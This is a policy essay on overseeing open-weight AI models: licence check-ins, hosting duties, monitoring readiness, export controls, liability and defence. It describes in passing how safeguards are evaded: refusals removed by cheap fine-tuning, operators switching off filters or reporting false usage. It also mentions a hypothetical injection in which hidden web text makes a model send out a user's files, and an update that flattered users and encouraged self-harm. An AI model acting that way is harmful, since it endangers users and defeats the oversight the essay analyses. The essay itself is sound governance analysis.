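A check-in rule would mostly bind companies that have auditors and people who never change their settings. It would do little to stop people who want to avoid it, because they could choose a model without a check, and many of the best ones come from China. The burden would fall on those who complied, and most heavily on hospitals, laboratories and armed forces that keep their machines off the internet.

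No such rule exists, so this section assumes a simple one. Anyone who publishes a capable model in the United States would have to include a check-in, popular runtimes would have to comply with it, and running the model without it would be illegal.

### Companies open to audit

A bank or a hospital chain would probably comply, because auditors and insurers would ask about the check-ins, former employees could report a breach, and a fine or a lost contract would cost more than checking in. Nobody has tested this with AI models, but software licences offer a rough comparison. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that 37% of the software installed on the world's PCs in 2017 was unlicensed, with 15% in the United States and 66% in China. The group has an interest in high figures, and its estimates combine company and home PCs, but such a wide gap between countries suggests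 that people pay more often where someone might enforce the licence.

Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. One example is an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

Even willing organisations can take years to comply if they have to replace equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural phone networks. The approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Replacing a model should be much easier, unless an organisation has built years of software and training around it.

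Companies that host open-weight models for others are even easier to regulate, but a regulator can order them to stop without needing a check-in. The rule would be most useful for regulating companies that run models internally, where outsiders can't see them.

### People who keep the default settings

Most ordinary users would leave a check switched on if it caused no trouble, because defaults can strongly influence what people do. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that 86% of new employees at a large American company joined its pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% of those hired earlier, who had to sign up. A check would probably work best in a model that comes with a phone or browser, because the user may not know it is there.

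People who download open-weight models are less typical, since they have passed over the usual choice, a hosted chatbot, often because they want privacy or fewer restrictions. They also tend to get their models from many different people. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributed about half of all downloads on the site to models from individuals and loosely organised groups. If a volunteer removed the check while adapting a model, everyone who downloaded that version would escape the rule, perhaps without knowing it.

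A regulator could focus on popular models. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, says that 1.5% of the site's models account for 99.2% of downloads. But the site had 2.96 million models by the end of July, so 1.5% is still about 44,000 models, and a newly altered copy of one would not be among them at first.

A home user who switched off the check would face almost no consequences, because nobody would notice. Many users would have no reason to switch it off until the server failed and the model stopped working. Some would then look for a version without the check.

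### People determined to avoid oversight

A determined user has very little reason to comply with the rule, since getting around the check is free or cheap. Someone planning to break into a company's network already risks prison, so a fine for running an unlicensed model is unlikely to deter them.

The rule could still help prosecutors. If police seized a suspect's computer for another reason, prosecutors could prove possession of an unlicensed model more easily than intent to attack someone. But this helps only after the police have found the suspect. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without guardrails, which suggests that plenty of people are willing to remove restrictions for others, although many of them surely have harmless motives.

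### Developers abroad

If a Chinese developer published a model without a check, people everywhere could use it instead, legally or illegally depending on where they lived. Several sources measure how widely people use Chinese models, but none measures what people run at home. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the new versions people made from them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models named in research papers. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) reported traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

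| Measure | Chinese share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads from Hugging Face | 41% | Year to spring 2026 |
| Downloads of leading open language models | 56% | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| New versions made from those models | 70% | February 2026 |
| Open-weight use in papers that rely on one model family | 60.5% | 2026 |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter, open and closed models | At least 65.8% | 23–29 November 2026 |

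The last figure is a minimum because it counts only Chinese models in the week's top ten. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of the platform's tokens that week, up from 31% a year earlier, although closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. All of this use is hosted, so regulators can reach it through the hosting companies.

Download counts are a closer measure of local use, but Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests can download the same small model repeatedly, while a large organisation may download a model once and use it heavily. Most downloads are also of models too small to worry a government. 腾讯科技 reports that, among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for 1%.

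An American who switched to a Chinese model to avoid a check would not have to accept a worse one, because by Raschka's measure Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly three months ahead of the best American open model. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American open releases would push the world towards Chinese models. A check-in rule is milder than a ban but would push in the same direction. Most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, so users could often switch to the original, which would not have the check.

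The US government has some means of pressure but has been reluctant to use all of them. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Sharma reports that the administration was also considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that a true ban on downloads might not be lawful.

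The Trump administration has been firmer about computing power. On 16 November it issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The United States could conceivably offer Chinese developers access to chips if they add a check to future models, but this would not affect the models they have already published.

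Beijing has more direct power over these developers. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, days later, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

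A Chinese developer may therefore need its own government's permission to publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "controllability" in a July speech, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. If Beijing ever required check-ins, it would presumably want to run the server itself.

### The case for a rule that only some people obey

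A rule that many people evade can still be worthwhile if the danger comes from the model rather than its user. Suppose researchers found that hidden text on a web page could make a popular model send out its user's files. Most users would want the model to stop running. If the authority stopped renewing 14-day tokens, copies that still had the check would stop running within two weeks, even if their owners hadn't heard about the flaw. Companies would have another reason to comply, because they could be liable for damage that occurred after a public warning.

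Deliberate misuse is different because the people who cause the most harm are the least likely to comply. If group *i* causes a share *hᵢ* of the harm, and a share *cᵢ* of the group complies, the rule can prevent at most the sum of *hᵢ* × *cᵢ* over all groups. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this limit varies with the type of harm.

| Group | Share that complies | Share of harm from a faulty model | Share of harm from deliberate misuse |
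|---|---|---|---|
| Companies open to audit | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| People who keep the defaults | 80% | 45% | 15% |
| People avoiding the check | 0% | 5% | 80% |
| **Most the rule could prevent** | | **84%** | **17%** |

If foreign models without a check made up 60% of each group's use, the totals would fall to 33% and 7%. The 7% is probably still too high, because people planning harm would be especially likely to choose those models.

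Supporters can also argue that a check-in rule already in place would let governments respond to a serious incident by withdrawing one model instead of banning open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that is neutral on banning open models, predicts that politicians will resist precautions until the first such incident and then ban open weights in a panic.

However, the delay may be less valuable than it seems. According to the same post, closed models are far enough ahead that their developers already have time to warn others about what open models will soon be able to do. A check-in would add some days or weeks, and only among people who complied. An emergency withdrawal could even help attackers for a while, because a hospital's security staff might lose the model they used to find weaknesses in their network while attackers kept theirs.

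### Machines that cannot connect

An air-gapped machine cannot reach a licence server, so under a strict rule its model would stop working when its first licence token expired. This would affect weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and some hospitals and factories, many of which chose a local model because they could not use a hosted one.

Staff could renew licences on an isolated network by carrying in a signed licence file by hand, perhaps on a disc. A laboratory with 200 machines and 30-day licences would need about 12 deliveries a year, since one file can cover all the machines. With annual licences it would need only one, but a machine could keep running for up to a year after the authority decided to stop it. Each delivery also brings something from outside into a network that is isolated to prevent that. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is thought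 to have reached an isolated network on a USB drive.

An organisation can also run a licence server inside its closed network. Its machines can then renew every day, and it can quickly cut off a stolen laptop. But the outside authority gives up control over individual machines. Although it can refuse to renew the internal server's own licence, it has to trust the organisation to police its own machines until that licence expires.

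Regulators could also exempt approved institutions. A defence ministry would surely get an exemption, but a small university laboratory might not have the staff to apply for one. The authority could no longer stop the exempt machines, and other users would have a reason to claim they needed an exemption too.

A check-in rule would also cause problems for scientists who are online, because other researchers need to be able to rerun an experiment years later on the same model. They can't do that if its licence server has closed. This would affect a lot of research. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

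Players of online games have lost products they paid for when a publisher closed its servers. An AI developer could protect its users from a similar loss by leaving a permanent licence with a trusted third party, who would release it if the developer went out of business. But anyone who stole that licence could use it to run every copy of the model without check-ins.

### What the server learns

A check-in normally reveals which device is running which model, when it checked in and, from its network address, roughly where it is, though it need not reveal what the user asks the model. A device that renews daily leaves 365 such records a year, while one that renews every 14 days leaves about 26. These records may not trouble a bank, but a journalist or a political activist may have chosen a local model so that nobody would have them.

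The authority could avoid collecting this information by issuing one public licence file for every copy of a model, stating, for example, that the model may run until 20 December. Users could get the file from any website or from a friend, so nobody would need to identify themselves and a failure of the official server would matter much less. An air-gapped laboratory could use the same file.

The authority could then withdraw a model from everyone, but could not cut off one abusive customer or count how many copies were running. A government worried about a dangerous model might accept those limits, but a company selling a closed model to 50 customers probably would not.

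### Who controls the server

Whoever signs the licences can decide whether other people's software keeps working. A company could use that power to retire an old model and push customers towards an expensive new one. A government could use it to pressure a newspaper or a political opponent. Astral Codex Ten calls open weights "the only way an AI can truly be the user's property", and a check-in would take away much of that ownership, even if the signer never refused anyone a licence.

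Users in other countries would have particular reason to worry, because they do not elect the government that controls the server. The June 2026 order to Anthropic specifically targeted foreign nationals. A hospital in Malaysia could reasonably fear that an American authority would stop renewing its licence during a trade dispute.

Sharma writes that governments in developing countries value open weights because they can keep the weights whatever happens to their relations with the supplier. Southeast Asia's main regional models mix American and Chinese base models, partly to avoid depending on either country. Sharma argues that these governments may become dependent on suppliers anyway, because they will need the next release. A check-in would also make them dependent on the supplier for the model they already have.

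American officials have long feared that China could use Huawei's network equipment as a wartime kill switch. A compulsory check-in would openly give whoever ran the server a similar power over other countries' AI models, and foreign buyers would probably react much as the US government did to Huawei.

Each country could run its own server and sign licences for its own users. No foreign government could then switch off a hospital's model, but withdrawing a model worldwide would require every country to cooperate. If one country refused, its licences could also keep copies running in other countries, unless each licence was tied to a device whose location the authority could confirm.

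Alternatively, several governments could share control of one server and renew licences automatically unless most of them voted to stop. This would protect users from a single hostile government, but a dangerous model would keep running while the governments argued, and for up to one more licence period after they agreed.

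## Which kinds of oversight depend on a connection, and what works without one?

A provider can monitor, update or stop a model only if the provider, or a company it can instruct, controls the machines running it. No provider has that control over an open-weight model on private hardware. But many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which regulators can impose rules on. When a model runs on private hardware, governments and developers have to rely on other measures, such as acting before release, restricting how models spread, or protecting the people and systems that a misused model might harm.

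### What a provider can do through a connection

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to recall those copies.

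The table shows which forms of oversight remain possible in four common arrangements. When a commercial host runs an open-weight model, the host, not the developer, has the oversight powers.

| Function | Hosted model | Closed model on a customer's premises | Open-weight model at a commercial host | Open-weight model on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes | Partly, if the contract and software allow it | Yes | No |
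| Suspend an account | Yes, within minutes | Yes, when the current key or token runs out | Yes, but the user can switch hosts | No |
| Update safeguards | Yes | Yes, if the customer needs the update to keep running | Yes, with filters outside the model | Only if the user installs them |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | After a delay, unless the customer has an unlocked copy | One host at a time | No |
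| Investigate an incident | Yes, while the logs last | With the customer's logs | Yes, while the logs last | Only with access to the user's machine |
| Verify a shutdown | Mostly | Partly, through attestation or inspection | For that host's servers | No |

Even a hosted model leaves only a temporary record. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. If a company discovers a break-in four months after it happened, the attacker's prompts may already be gone.

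Verifying a shutdown is harder than ordering one, because it requires showing that no working copy remains. Auditors can confirm that a provider's public service has stopped and inspect its servers for other copies. But even if police seize a private laptop, they can't show that its owner never copied the weights to a memory stick.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that reports are true, and seven restrict what the model or its users can do. Each mechanism has one of four readiness ratings.

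| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Usage records, output filters, account suspension |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs 2 to 3 years of further work | 2 | Attestation that an answer came from a secure enclave |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing, and may take 5 to 10 years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
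| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

The top rating means only that the technology is in use. Ansari separately assessed whether it would withstand a determined opponent, considering several kinds of adversary at three levels of capability. The next table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated adequate against two of these adversaries.

| Adversary's capability | Against a dishonest user | Against a dishonest organisation running the model |
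|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

The numbers in the last column are lower because nearly every mechanism relies on whoever operates the servers. An organisation with its own servers can switch off the filters and report false usage. Somebody who runs an open-weight model at home is both the user and the operator, so the last column fits their case better. Its numbers are still too high for them, because Ansari rated the products of large commercial providers. For a model on a consumer machine with no network supervisor, Ansari finds no shared means of monitoring and turns instead to controls in the chips.

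These counts are informed judgements rather than measurements. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person re-rated the readiness of seven mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step stricter on the other two.

The taxonomy gives more reason for optimism about oversight by commercial hosts. Fine-tuning can remove a behaviour that a developer trained into a model, but it doesn't affect a separate filter, usage limit or account suspension that the host controls. Google, for example, screens images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse, in addition to Anthropic's own checks. A host could screen the use of an open-weight model in the same way, even if the customer had altered the weights.

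### Open-weight does not mean unconnected

A server that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, so most people who want to use a model of that size will pay a host per token. For them, it works much like any other hosted model.

Hosted use is large. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. An RTX 5090 desktop running Muse Glimmer day and night at 233 tokens a second produces about 20 million a day, so matching Fireworks' total would take about 2 million desktops. The real number is probably much smaller, since that total presumably includes input tokens, which take less time to process than output tokens take to generate.

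I have found no reliable figure for how much open-weight models are used through hosts and how much on private machines. Surveys give only indirect evidence. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. It found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Of those using open models, 51% had one in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Their main difficulties included deployment, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, and few complained about the models' performance.

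A host does most of that work, which supports Constellation Research's prediction that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models themselves. But the survey results do not separate hosted from private use.

Mozilla, which ran the survey with SlashData, estimates that open models account for about a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter is much higher than their estimated share of use. The investor Tunguz put it at 69.1% in one snapshot, and OpenRouter put it at 78% for a week in late November. But OpenRouter is less representative, since MIT Sloan reports that it handles only about 1% of global spending on running AI models and attracts people who are already willing to use open ones.

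Hosts probably handle most use of the largest open-weight models, while private use is probably concentrated among smaller models. If so, a rule for hosts could cover much of the use of the most capable open models.

Some arrangements fall between a hosted service and a private machine. A customer can rent a bare server and install a model on it. The cloud company knows who is paying and can cut off the server, but doesn't normally look at what the customer runs. Ansari also describes decentralised networks, such as Petals, that split one request among many machines in different places. A regulator may have no single company to send an order to.

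### Measures that need no connection to the user

The other options differ mainly in when somebody has to act.

| Measure | When it must act | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing that includes fine-tuning | Before release | Publication of a model that proves too dangerous | Abilities that emerge later, and developers who don't test |
| Curation of training data | Before the main training | A model learning a specialised dangerous subject | Knowledge with good and bad uses, and information users supply |
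| Staged release | Before the weights are public | Publication of a model that causes harm in early use | Misuse that begins only after full release |
| Duties on hosts and download sites | At any time | Hosted use and easy new downloads | Existing private copies and foreign sites |
| Export controls on weights | Before publication | Transfers of unpublished weights abroad | Published weights, domestic misuse and foreign developers |
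| Liability | Before release, through the threat of a lawsuit | Careless releases by companies with money to lose | Defendants who are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay |
| Protection of likely targets | Before attackers gain the ability | Attacks with any model, open or closed | Systems nobody can fix in time, and harms with nothing to fix |

### Before the weights are public

The UK AI Security Institute considers data curation and full-access audits two of the most important techniques for open-weight models. In a full-access audit, testers have the weights and can alter the model, which matters because a test of the unaltered model largely measures refusals that users can remove. For many models, removing them costs at most a few hundred dollars in computing, so adding fine-tuning to a test need not be expensive, although expert testers cost more.

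Apart from OpenAI with gpt-oss, developers rarely report doing it. Casper and colleagues looked at the reports on ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences, and none mentioned staged release. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

A test also has to allow for later improvements. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of further training, combined with longer reasoning, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. A model that narrowly passes in December could exceed the limit by summer because users have found better ways to run it. The provider of a hosted model could then add safeguards, but the publisher of open weights needs to leave a margin from the start.

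Somebody also has to act on the result. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. It proposes tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. In September, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

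Data curation has to come first, before the model is trained. It has worked best for specialised biology, as the Deep Ignorance experiments showed. Cyber security is harder because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A developer may also not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

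A model with gaps in its knowledge might fill them by searching the web. Human experts search more effectively in their own field than other people do, and models may likewise search less effectively in fields they know little about. But Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this with large models, so it is unclear how much protection the gaps would give.

In a staged release, a developer might give a model first to selected testers, then to the public as a hosted service, and finally publish the weights. During the hosted stage, the developer can see how people use the model and change its plans. But a few months without detected misuse would be only weak evidence of safety, because someone who plans to misuse the model can wait for the weights to avoid being watched.

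Developers could add a stage in which the user's device runs part of the model and a server runs the rest. This would keep the developer involved in every answer. But the device has to contact the server for each token a language model generates, which slows the model down. Researchers have also already reconstructed small hidden parts of models. Casper and colleagues also consider computing on encrypted data, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Muse Glimmer has roughly a thousand times as many.

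### Duties on hosts and download sites

Regulators can require a host to check customers' identities, keep records, filter dangerous requests and stop running a model that the authorities have withdrawn. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes broad restrictions on open models, argues that policymakers should focus more on the companies that provide access to them. The AI Kill Switch Act would already cover the largest of these companies.

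A rule for hosts would have to cover altered models. Fireworks says more than 95% of its traffic comes from models that customers have specialised with their own data, so an order that named only the original version of a dangerous model might miss most of the copies in use.

Monitoring also reduces privacy. Ansari compares the inspection of individual prompts to communications surveillance, and finds it unsettled whether privacy law allows as much inspection as effective enforcement would need. If hosts had to read everything, some customers would move to their own hardware, where nobody could monitor them. A lighter rule could require hosts to record who ran which model and when, and to keep prompts only after a specific warning sign. Investigators would have less evidence, but fewer customers would have a reason to leave.

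Download sites matter most in the first days after a release, before copies spread. The UK AI Security Institute says that stopping downloads later can still slow a model's spread, and that developers can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Most users would probably accept a replacement that was at least as good, but people who wanted the dangerous ability would have good reason to keep the old version.

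Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar platforms struggle to reliably identify the models they should remove for breaking their rules, because they host so many models of so many kinds. Testing each one for hidden dangers would also require fine-tuning it, and a site may receive thousands of new models a day.

### What monitoring after release can show

Three of the 16 open problems in Casper and colleagues' survey concern tracing models after release. The aim is to work out which model somebody is using and how it has changed since its developer published it. The three methods answer different parts of that question:

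- **Watermarks** are hidden marks in a model's weights or behaviour that identify it. Common changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging with another model can make current marks in a model's output undetectable.
- **Heritage inference** compares the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other. It needs no hidden mark, but struggles with merged models, models trained on another's answers and deliberate disguise.
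- **Proof of training** is a cryptographic record of how a developer trained a model, for example without certain data. It is still far too expensive for models with billions of parameters.

Enforcing a withdrawal on Hugging Face should be much easier than mapping the ancestry of every model there, which would take millions of comparisons. The site would need to compare new uploads only with the models it has banned. With 2,000 uploads a day and 50 banned models, that is 100,000 comparisons a day, and Casper and colleagues say each comparison takes little compute. The check would catch plain copies and simple adaptations, which are probably what most people would download.

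Researchers can also learn a lot from what people share openly. They have found language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and have established that altered open-weight image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Such findings can help police and developers decide where to concentrate.

None of these methods can count the private copies of a model or reveal what their owners do with them. If someone downloads a model, alters it and never uploads the result, investigators have nothing to examine until the model's output appears somewhere. They may then be able to identify the model, but not necessarily the person. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though a careful offender can avoid leaving them.

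Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that open weights are difficult to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders. Cremean (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act as the central American statute for AI. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required exporters to get a licence for the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

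The exclusion is hard to avoid. A file posted on a public website is available in nearly every country at once, so requiring a licence to export open weights would in practice mean requiring one to publish them. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

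Export controls are more useful while a company still holds the only copies of a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can work only at the right chokepoints. One such point is the sale of a closed model to a foreign customer that wants to run it on its own premises. The government could refuse a licence before the weights left the country, or allow the sale only with a secure enclave and regular inspections.

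American export law cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it trained itself, but companies can try to make such models harder to build. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic added protections in October after alleging industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. These protections depend on a connection because they apply only to people who use Anthropic's hosted models. They may slow the development of the next open-weight model, but they cannot affect one that is already public.

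Badly designed controls can also hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, American law can treat sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague as an export, so a laboratory might hesitate to let its best foreign specialists test a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

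### Liability

The threat of a lawsuit can influence a developer before release, even though a court acts only after someone has been harmed. It works best on a large company with assets in the country where the victim sues. Such a company would have to compare the benefits of publishing a model's weights with the damages it could face for years afterward, since it could not withdraw the model.

Responsibility is much harder to assign for open weights than for a hosted model. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, a volunteer removes its refusals, another volunteer compresses it, and a criminal in a third country uses the result to attack a hospital. The hospital may be unable to identify the volunteers or the criminal, and might struggle to collect damages from the company. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often go through many such stages in different countries,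 which makes it hard to establish who is accountable.

Broad liability could also persuade American developers to stop publishing while foreign ones continued. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, partly because Chinese models have become the usual choice worldwide. A safe harbour generally protects a company from some legal claims if it meets certain conditions. Most developers do not now report testing their models with fine-tuning, but they would have a strong reason to do so if the safe harbour required them to run these tests and publish the results.

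Some officials have considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A court could enforce this liability more easily because hosts are identifiable businesses, but it would not affect people who download the same models. It would also meet strong opposition. An essay in Lawfare reports that more than 230 other companies and organisations had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

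### Protecting likely targets

A hospital that fixes a weakness in its network is safer whether the attacker uses a hosted model, an altered open-weight one or no AI at all. Open-weight models are also a few months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, so defenders can use the closed models to look for weaknesses before open models are able to find them.

Defenders need both access to those models and staff who can act on the results. Truth on the Market favours a mix of open and closed models partly so that defensive tools can spread widely. A small hospital might use an open-weight model to check its systems without sending sensitive details to anyone else. But finding a weakness is often quicker than fixing it. Some medical equipment runs on old software that its maker no longer updates, so the hospital may have to isolate or replace the equipment.

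Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks are an obstacle to someone who has learned from a local model what to order, although that person could still buy from a supplier that does no screening.

Defenders cannot prevent other harms by repairing a system. For example, someone who uses a local image model to make sexual images of a real child does not need to break into anything. Police and websites can look for the images and the people who share them, but usually only after the harm has begun.
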